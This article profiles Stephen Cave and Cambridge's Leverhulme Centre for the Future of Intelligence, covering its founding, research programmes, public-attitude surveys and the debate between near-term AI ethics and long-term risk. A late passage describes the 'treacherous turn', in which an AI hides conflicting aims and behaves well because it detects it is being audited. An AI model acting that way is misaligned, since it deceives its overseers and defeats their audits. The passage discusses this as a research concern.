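# Stephen Cave and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

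## How the centre was founded and what Cave was hired to do

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies the nature, ethics and effects of artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in October 2016 with a ten-year, £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British funder of academic research. It began with partner groups at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. According to the centre's *About the project*, machine learning researchers work there alongside philosophers, historians and literary scholars.

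Stephen Cave became CFI's first executive director in 2016 and is now its academic director. According to his profile on the website of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, the Cambridge institute that now houses CFI, he took a PhD in philosophy at Cambridge, spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat, and then returned to writing and academic life. His popular philosophy book *Immortality* (2012) is about the wish to live for ever and its part in driving civilisation.

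Cave has run the centre since it opened, but some of the credit for it belongs to others. By the time the University announced his appointment in July 2016, they had already written the proposal, won the funding, brought in the partner universities and taken the senior academic posts.

### The proposal and the grant

The money came from an open competition. In *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), the Leverhulme Trust offered up to £10 million over ten years to each of a set of new research centres. It wanted "disruptive" thinking on a topic that mattered to present-day societies, preferably from disciplines that did not usually work together, and said it favoured research that was "somewhat higher risk". Each university could lead only one bid, so Cambridge had to choose the proposal about the future of AI over any others its departments might have wanted to submit.

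The idea grew out of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats of human extinction or civilisational collapse. Huw Price, then the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy, had founded CSER in 2012 with the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn (CSER, *Huw Price*). Its executive director was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the University of Cambridge (2015) said in its press release of 3 December 2015 that it had developed the winning proposal with him. Price was to direct the new centre, and the Trust listed the award under his name. The announcements do not show how much of the proposal each man drafted.

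They had help from the Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH), a Cambridge centre that supports work across disciplines. Price said in the University's release that a bid spanning four universities could not have succeeded without it. *Pioneering intelligent futures*, published by Price's college, Trinity, also credits CRASSH and CSER with "pivotal roles" in the proposal.

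According to CRASSH, Ó hÉigeartaigh also led research programmes from 2011 to 2015 at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford institute that the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed from 2005 until it closed in 2024. So the man who developed the CFI proposal had worked at both of the older institutes that would exist alongside it.

The Trust made four awards in this first round, and its newsletter the following month listed CFI with centres for forensic science at Dundee, functional materials at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). CFI received the full £10 million, an average of £1 million a year for Cambridge and three partners. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) expected the centre to create about ten postdoctoral posts across the sites. He valued the length of the grant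 more than its size. Research on the long-run effects of AI had depended on short grants and private gifts, including a $10 million programme that Elon Musk had funded earlier that year, and he thought a decade of secure funding would let good people expect a lasting career in the field. He also hoped to raise further funding so that the centre would outlive the grant.

Ó hÉigeartaigh published that account with the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology and had held an influential conference on AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. He wrote that CFI would have the safe and beneficial long-term development of AI "at its core", but he gave it a wider remit than CSER's work on catastrophic risk and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). CFI would also work on nearer problems such as autonomous weapons. In its release, the University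 also promised both short-term and long-term work, but the Trust mentioned only long-term impacts in its newsletter. The founders had therefore planned the breadth that people later associated with CFI at least seven months before Cave's name came up in public.

### The hub and its spokes

CFI has a hub at Cambridge and "spokes", which are partner groups at other universities, each with its own lead. Price headed the hub as academic director. His deputy was Zoubin Ghahramani, Cambridge's Professor of Information Engineering and a specialist in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data.

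Bostrom led the Oxford spoke, which in practice meant FHI. The Oxford Martin School, FHI's parent body, described FHI in *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) as the world's largest institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI. Bostrom said the money would let FHI expand its own research. That was a natural aim for the head of an institute, but also an early sign that the partners would come to CFI with plans of their own.

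Murray Shanahan, whose field is cognitive robotics, led the group at Imperial College London. He explained its plans to Mendoza in *Artificial intelligence*, an interview on the college's website. One project concerned the transparency of machine decisions. If a program recommends a medical treatment or an arrest, people need to be able to find out how it reached that decision. Engineers can build the system so that its reasoning is easier to inspect, or add tools afterwards that show the choices it faced. Another project concerned what the philosopher Aaron Sloman called "the space of possible minds", in which human minds are one kind among many. Shanahan planned to work on it with Cambridge researchers who study the intelligence of crows and their relatives.

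The lead at Berkeley was Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who had said that the arrival of human-level machine intelligence could be "the biggest event in human history".

Although the proposal for CFI came out of CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) describes the planned CFI as a "stand-alone centre". This bears on Cave's job because CFI would work closely with CSER but could not simply borrow its management. The University placed CFI in the School of Arts and Humanities, which was unusual for a centre whose deputy director and two of three spoke leads worked on AI itself.

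### The first hire

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in December 2015 that the "first priority" was to find an executive director, who would start in October 2016. Researchers would most likely follow in April 2017. He gave no reason for that order, but the schedule partly explains it. About ten people would be arriving at several universities to work in a centre that did not yet exist, and somebody had to spend the six months before that setting it up.

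None of the senior figures could easily have run the centre. Price and Ghahramani held Cambridge chairs, Bostrom was running FHI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was running CSER. Shanahan said CFI would let him split his time more evenly between building AI and thinking about its consequences, a much smaller commitment than running a centre.

As CSER's founding executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed that centre's research vision with its founders, secured its funding and recruited its team, according to CRASSH. CFI's founding executive director would start with the core funding secured and much of the vision written, but would still have to recruit the team and get four universities to work as one centre.

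The University of Cambridge graded the job as a full-time senior research associateship in central Cambridge. Its job notice, *Senior Research Associate*, describes the duties only as a "key role" in developing CFI's research and its wider collaborations. Candidates needed a PhD in a relevant subject, with enough technical skill and background to "engage credibly" with people in AI and computer science.

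A fuller description of the post comes from a 2025 University advert for temporary cover, carried by the job board Jobijoba. By then the executive director oversaw the centre's day-to-day management, contributed to its long-term planning and funding strategy, and worked regularly with the leaders of the spokes. Cave's years in the job may well have shaped that description, so it is a better guide to what the post became than to how it was described to him in 2016.

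Other people led most of the individual research projects. Each project has its own academic leader, as Price explained to fellow philosophers of science in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. As executive director, Cave had to make sure the projects formed a coherent centre.

### Why a diplomat

The University of Cambridge announced its choice of Cave on 4 July 2016 under the headline *Award winning writer will oversee Artificial Intelligence research collaboration* (2016). The headline omits his background in philosophy and diplomacy, but it is a reasonable way to present him. The founders had said they wanted CFI to lead a global conversation about AI, and Cave had written on philosophy and science for newspapers including the *Financial Times* and the *New York Times*.

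Cave's published biographies list training in philosophy but none in computing, so on paper an AI researcher would have met the advert's technical requirement more easily. But CFI had technical knowledge from Ghahramani, Russell and Shanahan, and Shanahan already thought of himself as a "translator" between the engineers and the philosophers. A fourth AI specialist would have added little to this, and would have had to put research aside to run an organisation.

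The harder problem was that Cave, as a senior research associate, could not give orders to Bostrom or Russell, who worked for other universities and had built reputations long before CFI existed. As executive director, he had to run a collaboration between four universities by agreement, and his earlier career looks like direct preparation for that. According to *Dr Stephen Cave*, a profile by the Cambridge science and policy network CSaP, he worked on international treaty negotiations. A 2019 biography, the Live Forever Club's *Stephen Cave*, gives more detail but is a weaker source, from a website for enthusiasts of longer life. According to that page, he was First Secretary (Europe) at the British Embassy in Berlin and then went on secondment to the German Foreign Ministry, where he represented Germany in the European Union. If so, he had argued another country's case among governments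 that each had their own.

This is an inference from what the job involved, but Cave's own remarks from his first months support it. In *AI* (Armstrong 2017), a March 2017 interview for the magazine of the innovation foundation Nesta, he said that no one discipline owned the subject or treated it systematically. CFI had to bring the people who build algorithms together with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists until they had a shared language. He hoped that new ideas and joint conclusions would follow quickly, "but the first step is learning how to talk to each other." An AI researcher might have said the same, but would have belonged to one of the disciplines being brought together. Cave was not wholly neutral either, since his discipline was philosophy, but he had spent most of the previous fifteen years or so outside any university department.

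### The launch and the word "founder"

CFI opened on 19 October 2016 with an evening event in Cambridge's David Attenborough Building. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the main speech, which the University of Cambridge printed in full in *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*. He began by joking that people spend a great deal of time studying history, which is mostly the history of stupidity, so it was a welcome change that some were studying the future of intelligence instead.

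He saw no deep difference between what a brain can achieve and what a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers can in theory match human intelligence and exceed it. He said the gains might include ending disease and poverty and repairing some of the damage industry had done to nature. The dangers he listed were powerful autonomous weapons, new ways for the few to oppress the many, great disruption to the economy and, further off, an AI with a will that conflicts with ours. He said powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which.

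Maggie Boden, a pioneer of AI research at the University of Sussex and a member of CFI's advisory board, also spoke. She said that AI's limitations become grave dangers when people use it uncritically, whereas Hawking worried chiefly about what AI might become able to do. The seven projects CFI announced for its first three years had room for both concerns.

The next day The Long + Short's *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016) named Price and Cave together as the centre's leaders. They did lead it, but that does not make them joint founders. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Completed Projects* calls Price "Founder", and the University of Cambridge's *Sean O hEigeartaigh* calls Ó hÉigeartaigh a "cofounder". Both titles fit the history of the proposal. Cave was the founding executive director, meaning the first person to hold that office. Cambridge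 uses the phrase the same way at CSER, where the founders are Price, Rees and Tallinn and the founding executive director is Ó hÉigeartaigh.

CFI's founders brought Cave in to turn a funded proposal into a working centre, so he did not found it in the sense of having the idea or winning the grant. He did this work under Price, who was academic director from the launch until October 2021, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Huw Price*.

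## Setting up the research programmes

CFI had funding for ten years, but its first research plan covered only three. In those years it ran several small projects at once, each led by an academic with a post in an existing department. Marta Halina, a philosopher of cognitive science, led the project on kinds of intelligence. Adrian Weller, a machine learning researcher, led the project on trust and transparency, according to the Cambridge Machine Learning Group's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016). Other leaders came from politics and the philosophy of science. Cave probably had little to do with choosing the topics, since the University announced his appointment in July 2016 and the projects in October.

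At the launch, the University of Cambridge counted seven projects, while the magazine Wired counted nine. The project names suggest how both could be right. The University named four: science and value, responsible innovation, autonomous weapons, and trust and transparency. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* lists six from the centre's website, including three that the University did not name: kinds of intelligence, agents and persons, and value alignment (how to keep AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values). The centre's archive of finished work adds two more from the early period to these seven, which makes nine. One is on politics and democracy, and the other is on "horizon-scanning", which meant mapping possible AI breakthroughs and their social consequences.

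This reconciliation is plausible but not certain. The archive lists a "Research Exercise Leader" from 2016, so CFI may have classed horizon-scanning as an exercise and left it out of the count. Politics is harder to explain, because the day before the launch the University of Cambridge (2016) had named AI and democracy among the first topics.

### The case for small projects

Cave told Armstrong in March 2017 that thinking about AI was still at a very early stage, which gave CFI a chance to shape it and to build a community around it. This was a good reason to start small, since nobody yet knew which questions would matter or which methods would work, and a three-year project is easy to drop. The arrangement also suited the leaders, who could each take on a project without leaving their departments.

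The danger was that the projects would have nothing to do with one another. According to Cave, the centre did not yet have a shared language, and separate projects do little to create one. An engineer and a philosopher can both work on "agents" for three years without discovering that they mean different things by the word.

Funding had the same effect. In its *Unit-level environment template* for REF 2021, the national assessment of university research, the University of Cambridge called recruitment at CFI and CSER "necessarily adventitious". The two centres hired wherever they could find funding. By then CFI had raised about £2 million on top of the Leverhulme grant, and every new funder had its own interests.

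CFI responded by gathering the projects into larger programmes. No single date marks the change, and the University describes Halina's work as a programme from 2016 onwards, but the groupings were in place by 2020. An early set of five included one called Philosophy and Ethics of AI, which Alexandrova and John had led. By September 2025 that one had gone, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence listed these five:

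- Kinds of Intelligence, which studies machines, humans and other animals together
- AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), on the safety of long-term AI development
- AI: Narratives and Justice, on the cultures that shape AI and the consequences for social justice
- AI: Trust and Society, on the effects of AI systems in use today
- AI: Innovation and Praxis, on methods and tools for building AI well

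Most of the first projects ended roughly on the original schedule. The leader of the research exercise finished in 2019. According to CFI, Runciman, Alexandrova and John stopped leading their projects in March 2020, but the University gives 2019 for Alexandrova and John. Seven of the nine early projects are now in the archive. The other two, Kinds of Intelligence and Trust and Transparency, have close counterparts among the current programmes.

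### Kinds of intelligence

Halina's project, like Shanahan's plans at Imperial, treated human intelligence as only one kind among many. Cave argued for this view in his interview with Armstrong. People have always defined intelligence as being like a human, he said, and then as being like certain humans. Academics took a very long time to accept that crows and octopuses might be intelligent in their own ways, and he thought that talk of "human-level" AI repeated the error. Even the first pocket calculator was vastly better at arithmetic than a person and did not make occasional slips. A machine can be superb at one kind of reasoning and terrible at another, in combinations not found in humans, so a single human scale will always misplace it. Cave also thought the issue mattered politically, because Western philosophers have a long tradition of holding that the intelligent should rule, so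 a decision about who counts as intelligent can become a decision about power.

This rules out one yardstick but does not supply another. Halina's group found one in comparative psychology, where researchers have spent a century designing tests for subjects that cannot talk. Typically they put food in an apparatus that an animal can get into only if it has the ability being tested. *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team moved such tests into a simulated arena. The team included AI researchers from Imperial and Valencia, the Cambridge psychologist Lucy Cheke, and Halina, so on this project, at least, several disciplines did work together.

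A program in the arena received only the pixels of what was in front of it. It could go forwards or backwards and turn left or right, and it earned reward by reaching food. The team wrote 300 tasks with three variations each, for a total of 900 tests in 12 categories. In one test, the food sat inside a transparent cylinder that was open only at the ends, so the program had to move away from the food to get it. In another, taking a piece of green food within easy reach ended the test, but a program that waited before taking it would also collect yellow food rolling slowly towards it.

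In 2019 the team ran the tests as a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. When Crosby and Beyret announced it, they said that AI had made great progress on hard problems and "it is now time to tackle the easy ones." Sixty teams worked on their entries over four months. They could build any practice arena they liked, but they never saw the real tests. AI developers at the time usually let a program practise on the task it would face, which makes it hard to tell an ability from a memorised routine.

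The leading entries struggled even with easy tests. The best score by any of them was 88.4% on simple Y-shaped mazes, but 31.1% on detours such as the cylinder, 25.6% on object permanence (the knowledge that a thing still exists when it is out of sight) and 9.5% on tool use. For comparison, the organisers wrote a crude program that steered towards food-coloured pixels and away from bad ones. It scored 72.5% on the Y-mazes and zero on detours and object permanence.

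The tests on gravity were the most informative. The better entries averaged 30.6% on them, while the crude program got 40.7%. When the organisers watched the recordings, they saw that many programs failed to recognise food in the upper half of their view, apparently because their makers had trained them mostly with food on the ground. An ordinary performance score would not have revealed that the programs had learned something narrower than "go to the food". Denys Makoviichuk, who won under the team name Trrrrr, had guarded against such failures by checking his program's behaviour between rounds of training and adjusting the practice arenas. He also gave it a small reward for moving upwards, which taught it to look for ramps.

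The competition did not show that animals would have done better. GoodAI, which supported the contest, describes its aim in *Animal-AI Olympics results* (2020) as benchmarking AI against several animal species, but Crosby and colleagues were still working on direct comparisons when they published, and no crow had been tested in the arena. The scores also reflect what small teams could train in four months of 2019, so they are not a guide to AI in 2026.

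The contest is also in some tension with Cave's argument for it. He objected to human likeness as the goal of AI, but Crosby and colleagues presented animal tests as a stepping stone towards "more complex human-like general intelligence".

After the contest, the organisers published all 900 tests so that future entrants could train on them, and began writing a new hidden set. Cheke took over the programme from Halina in 2020. One current project is the Atlas of Intelligences, which is to collect research on minds and mind-like systems, from bacteria to magpies. Cave had called an "atlas of intelligence" a very ambitious project in 2017. He oversaw the Olympics but was not one of its designers. He has a direct part in the Atlas, which the Institute for Technology and Humanity now lists among his projects.

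### AI narratives

Of all CFI's research, Cave did most to lead the work on AI narratives, the stories people tell about intelligent machines. His interview with Armstrong shows why he thought these stories mattered. He said he did not lie awake worrying about robots with machine guns. He thought it just as big a risk that the public would turn against AI, as it had against genetically modified food, and lose the benefits. If he was right, what people imagine when they hear the term "AI" matters a good deal.

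CFI began the project with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. They held a series of workshops on how people portray AI, what effect this has, and what could be learned from how earlier technologies had reached the public. CFI's *AI Narratives* lists seven authors for the final report, including Cave and the literary scholar Kanta Dihal. It names the Royal Society's chief science policy officer as project leader, so even here Cave shared the lead.

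He and Dihal then sorted the stories common in the English-speaking West into four hopes, each with a matching fear. For example, the hope that machines will free us from drudgery is matched by the fear that they will leave us without work. *Scary Robots*, by Cave, Kate Coughlan and Dihal, tested the scheme on the British public. Coughlan worked at the BBC, which supplied an online panel run by the market research firm GfK. The 1,078 responses were weighted to match the population. Respondents who had heard of AI then saw all eight stories in random order, without being told which were hopes and which were fears.

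| Story: "AI might ..." | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease (hope): make daily life easier | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear): replace the need for humans | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Immortality (hope): let us live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear): make us more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
| Gratification (hope): become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
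| Alienation (fear): make us prefer AI to people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope): strengthen our military power | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising (fear): make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only two of the four hopes in Cave and Dihal's scheme raised more excitement than concern. The other two, the perfect friend and smarter weapons, worried people on balance. This is a problem for the scheme, because it classes as hopes two things that most of the people asked did not hope for.

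Of the 622 people who tried to describe AI to an imaginary friend, 42% gave a sensible account, more than the researchers had expected. A quarter mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues worried that picturing AI as robots would draw attention to killer machines and away from biased algorithms. They also found that 61.8% felt unable to influence how AI develops, and one person wrote, "Who is going to ask me?"

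Cave and colleagues wrote that most respondents thought four of the stories likely to come true, but fewer than half chose "likely" for any story. For those four, more people chose "likely" than "unlikely". The researchers also admitted a mistake in the wording of the obsolescence story, which mentioned jobs, relationships and socialising together, so the 51% who were concerned were not all worried about work. The question about feelings used a single scale from concerned to excited, so respondents could not record being strongly both.

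Later surveys have asked more concrete questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a November 2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents about eight actual uses of AI, which oversampled people with low incomes or few digital skills. Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs* covers a 2026 study in which one person in five expected AI to destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, and nearly six in ten agreed with a prediction that it could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. The questions differ too much from those in Cave's survey to show how far the fear has grown, but it now concerns particular jobs and dates.

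Cave had told Armstrong that he would like to see more research on how different cultures perceive AI. CFI later did this research in a project called Global AI Narratives, funded jointly by the Templeton World Charity Foundation and the AI company DeepMind. DeepMind's £175,000 is the largest grant listed in REF 2021's *AI narratives*, just ahead of Templeton's £174,955. The company had an obvious interest in how the public imagines its products, but nothing suggests that it influenced the findings. The programme has since moved towards questions of justice. CFI now describes strands on gender and race, on the history of AI, and on how people imagine drones as well as use them. Cave's co-edited books followed the same course, from *AI Narratives* (2020) to *Imagining AI* and *Feminist AI* (both 2023).

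### AI policy

The Policy and Responsible Innovation project studied how technologists, policymakers and others would have to work together for AI to develop responsibly. Ó hÉigeartaigh probably led it, since the University's account of the policy work lists him as a CFI project leader. The work consisted of writing evidence, holding workshops and talking to officials, so its results are harder to measure than test scores.

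The clearest case is the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body that the UK government announced in its autumn 2017 budget. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has described the steps that led to it. In May 2016 Price recommended a standing body on data and AI to a House of Commons committee, which then called for a standing commission on AI. In June 2017 the Royal Society and the British Academy proposed a body to oversee data governance. That September, CFI members told a House of Lords committee that such a body should also cover AI. Cave welcomed the government's announcement, saying that CFI had "long been supporters of such a Centre".

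The original recommendation came from Price, who made it before the University announced Cave's appointment. Cave contributed later, when officials had to decide what the new body would do. In the University of Cambridge's *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, Cora Govett, a senior civil servant, credits him with "critical help" in establishing the need for the body and says he "heavily shaped" its early programme of work. The University collected this testimonial for REF 2021, which affects its funding, so it had good reason to choose a favourable one. But Govett ran the team concerned and was specific about what Cave did. The University also conceded that CFI was one of many organisations lobbying for the change.

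CFI had helped to secure an advisory body for AI, but it could not make later governments keep that body in its original form. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, and it became a unit inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

CFI's work for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, has had a more lasting result. While Nuffield was setting up the Ada Lovelace Institute with £5 million over five years, it commissioned CFI to map the research questions in AI ethics. Nuffield's chief executive said that CFI's conclusions had informed the institute's mission and strategy. The institute also ran the larger public survey in 2024.

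The original policy project is now archived. AI:FAR has taken on questions of long-term governance, and some of the practical work has moved to Innovation and Praxis. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), researchers there are building a step-by-step tool to help developers of high-risk systems comply with the European Union's AI Act. CFI was asking governments to set up institutions in 2016, and it now also helps companies follow existing laws.

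### Careers in the field

The lasting careers Ó hÉigeartaigh had hoped for proved hard to provide. Although the centre had secure funding, the University of Cambridge acknowledged that most people at CFI and CSER had contracts that were fixed-term or depended on funding, and that this made careers difficult. The centres therefore encouraged young researchers to keep publishing in their original disciplines in case they needed to return to them. Karina Vold left CFI for a tenure-track post in Toronto, while Rune Nyrup and Jess Whittlestone were promoted within the centres, but on new grants. The University presented these three as success stories but did not say how many others had left the field.

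Henry Shevlin's career is a better test because it spans most of the grant period. He came to Cambridge in 2017 and became an associate director of CFI, head of its teaching and co-director of Kinds of Intelligence. In May 2026 he joined Google DeepMind with the title "Philosopher". Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* lists his subjects there as machine consciousness, relationships between humans and AI, and readiness for artificial general intelligence. He continues to teach and do research at CFI part-time.

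In one sense this is what the founders wanted. A philosopher spent nine years on questions about artificial minds and became so established in the field that a leading AI company created a job for him. But the founders had expected a university centre to support such careers, and the Leverhulme grant runs out in 2026. If the lasting posts are at AI companies, the people best qualified to judge those companies will increasingly work for them. Shevlin's part-time arrangement keeps him at the centre for now, but it also gives a co-director of one of CFI's five programmes a second employer with a large stake in the questions he studies.

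## Placing present-day ethics beside long-term risk

CFI brought people who worried about biased algorithms and loss of privacy into the same centre as people who worried about AI with superhuman abilities. Elsewhere these were often separate groups. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who moved into AI safety in 2022, had assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing until he learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, thought this was an exaggeration, but not as much of one as he would have liked.

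The dispute was under way before CFI opened. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and said they started from different places. Many futurists start from the ethical principle that all lives count equally, including future lives, and there may be far more of those than there are people alive now. They conclude that anything that could change the course of civilisation outweighs everything else, even if it is unlikely or centuries away. Presentists start from existing systems and distrust speculation about future ones. Baum's most uncomfortable example was racial bias in the software that American courts use to assess criminals. Both sides can appeal to the principle that everyone counts equally, but presentists see the bias as a plain injustice, while a strict futurist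 may think it hardly matters because it may have little effect on the long run.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2015 announcement had put long-term safety first, but within a few years near-term problems were as prominent. Cave and four others at CFI co-wrote *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (Whittlestone, Nyrup et al., 2019), a research roadmap for the Nuffield Foundation. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) charted the field by how advanced the AI under study was and how far in the future its effects lay. They put New York's AI Now Institute in the corner for present systems and immediate effects, and Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI among the distant effects. They showed CFI covering much more of the chart than either. Whittlestone worked at CFI, so the assessment was not independent, but it matches the centre's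 list of projects.

### The bridging argument

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for this breadth in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). According to CSER, the new journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* had invited them to contribute, and their paper filled two pages of its first issue. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CFI and CSER, so they were already trying to do in Cambridge what they recommended to the whole field.

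Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that researchers working on near-term and long-term concerns about AI have good reason to take each other's work seriously, without claiming that the concerns are the same. In the usual division, near-term concerns are "immediate or imminent challenges", such as privacy and algorithmic bias. Long-term concerns are less certain, and include the risk that AI will develop broad superhuman capabilities. A separate community seems to have formed around each, and people often treat the two sets of issues as entirely disconnected, which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh called a mistake.

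People who care about the long term should look at present-day work because the research directions, policies and collaborations it produces could significantly affect later outcomes. People who care about the present could use the long-term side's big-picture forecasting and contingency planning.

Transparency, the subject of one of CFI's first projects, can illustrate all four links. Suppose a parole board uses a program to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and nobody can see what the estimate rests on. The program may be using postcode as a stand-in for race. Superhuman AI raises a related problem, because nobody can tell what such a system is trying to achieve without seeing inside it. A method for inspecting the parole program might be developed to inspect the later system too, which makes it a useful research direction. A law that requires the program's maker to allow inspection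 is a policy legislators can extend. The engineers and lawyers who made the law workable will already know how to collaborate when a harder case arises. In return, a forecaster can warn legislators that the next generation of programs will work differently, so that they do not write a rule that is soon out of date.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the links between present-day ethics and long-term risk are real. An inspection method that works on a simple scoring program may fail on a system thousands of times larger. Even where the links are real, they are a reason for researchers to read the other side's papers, but a director can't use them to decide which side should get the next post.

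### The race as a story

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already worked together on a subject that concerned both present-day ethics and long-term risk. In November 2017 they finished *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), a paper on the claim that companies and countries are racing to develop AI. They accepted that the claim was partly true. Industry groups were competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh considered the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race.

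The distinction matters because the story of a race can do harm before any race exists. A government that believes a rival is ahead has a motive to cut corners on safety. If the rival notices and does the same, a race begins. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned of weaker safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. They also discussed how researchers could respond and how people might describe AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

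The paper applied the method of CFI's narratives work to long-term risk. The audience was now governments and companies instead of the public, and the story could change what they built. The paper shared the best-paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. CSER noted in *Best Paper Award* (2018) that the sponsor was the Partnership on AI, an organisation of the leading AI firms. Some of the firms involved in the competition the paper warned about had therefore sponsored its prize.

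Race talk was evidently still strong enough to need rebutting eight years after Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about its dangers. In June 2026 the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), also at Cambridge, published a collection of essays against treating AI as a zero-sum contest, with contributors including the economist Diane Coyle and the war historian Lawrence Freedman. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors think the framing is powerful more because it can become self-fulfilling than because it is accurate.

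### Objections to the two labels

Carina Prunkl, of FHI, and Whittlestone objected to the words "near-term" and "long-term" themselves. They argued that the labels run together four separate choices about what to study:

- Capabilities: today's AI systems, or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: effects on society now, or effects far in the future.
- Certainty: problems that people understand fairly well, or speculative ones.
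- Extremity: effects of every size, or mainly the very largest.

Each of these dimensions is a sliding scale, and a researcher can be at the near end of one and the far end of another. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh define near-term concerns mainly by when they arise and long-term concerns partly by how uncertain they are, so some questions fall between the labels. If today's biased algorithms entrench inequality for generations, the technology is current but the effect is long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected such questions because they fit neither label, and they placed most of their own work among them.

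They also showed how the labels lead people to misunderstand each other. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni had answered Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Stuart Russell, who led CFI's Berkeley spoke, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom had never said it was coming soon. The two sides actually disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

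Most of this supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion but counts against the terms they use. If researchers differ by degrees on four scales, they have more potential common ground than the image of a bridge between two sides suggests. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends one such area, the likely effects of AI over the next five to fifteen years. Work on current harms tends to come after the damage, as with racial bias in parole software, while work on human-level AI is often too abstract to guide a decision today. Some problems in between may be close enough to study while there is still time to prevent them.

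Prunkl and Whittlestone also found that the problems with the highest stakes are often the most speculative. Even with better labels, a researcher who wants both high stakes and firm evidence usually has to give up some of one to get the other.

### Shared policies and separate reasons

Some people who work on long-term risk worry that talk of common ground can hide such conflicts. They accept examples like transparency, where the present and future problems are alike. They object to looser connections, such as the suggestion that society needs a universal basic income because automation leads to superintelligent robots with aims unlike ours. Hostile superintelligence is a different problem from unemployment, and a basic income does nothing to prevent it. Readers who notice this may dismiss the whole argument, while others may decide that long-term risk is just present harm on a larger scale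 and neglect dangers that have no present equivalent.

The "treacherous turn", a danger named by Bostrom and described by Häggström, may be of this kind. An AI whose aims conflict with ours hides them until it is strong enough to act. Auditing for racial bias does little to prepare us for a system that behaves well because it detects that it is being audited.

The objection does not refute Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who claimed only that there were many connections, but it shows that a shared topic is not enough. Somebody also has to check whether the two sides want the same thing done about it. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, took up the call for a bridge and proposed a way to build one. Charlotte Stix had helped with research for CFI's Nuffield roadmap, and Matthijs Maas had joined CSER. They borrowed the "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, in which people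 agree on what to do without agreeing on why. It suits cases where the practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute will not end soon. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was agreed in this way.

Stix and Maas gave the example of technology that lets authorities watch citizens and shape their behaviour. People with near-term concerns want to restrict it because of surveillance and manipulation now, while people with long-term concerns fear that one generation could use it to impose its values on all later ones. Both can support the same law. Stix and Maas also thought divided experts lose influence because politicians come to treat them as rival interest groups. They cited nanotechnology as a warning, because a public feud in 2003 reduced the field to a caricature. As a model, they cited the group of scientists who agreed on concrete aims for missile defence and helped bring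 about the 1972 treaty limiting it.

They acknowledged that an agreement that leaves out the reasons behind it may collapse when circumstances change, and that nobody will know in advance where it will fail. It may also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst outcome would be agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits nobody to anything and still discourages further argument. This is a real risk for a centre like CFI, where people have good reason to be polite to colleagues.

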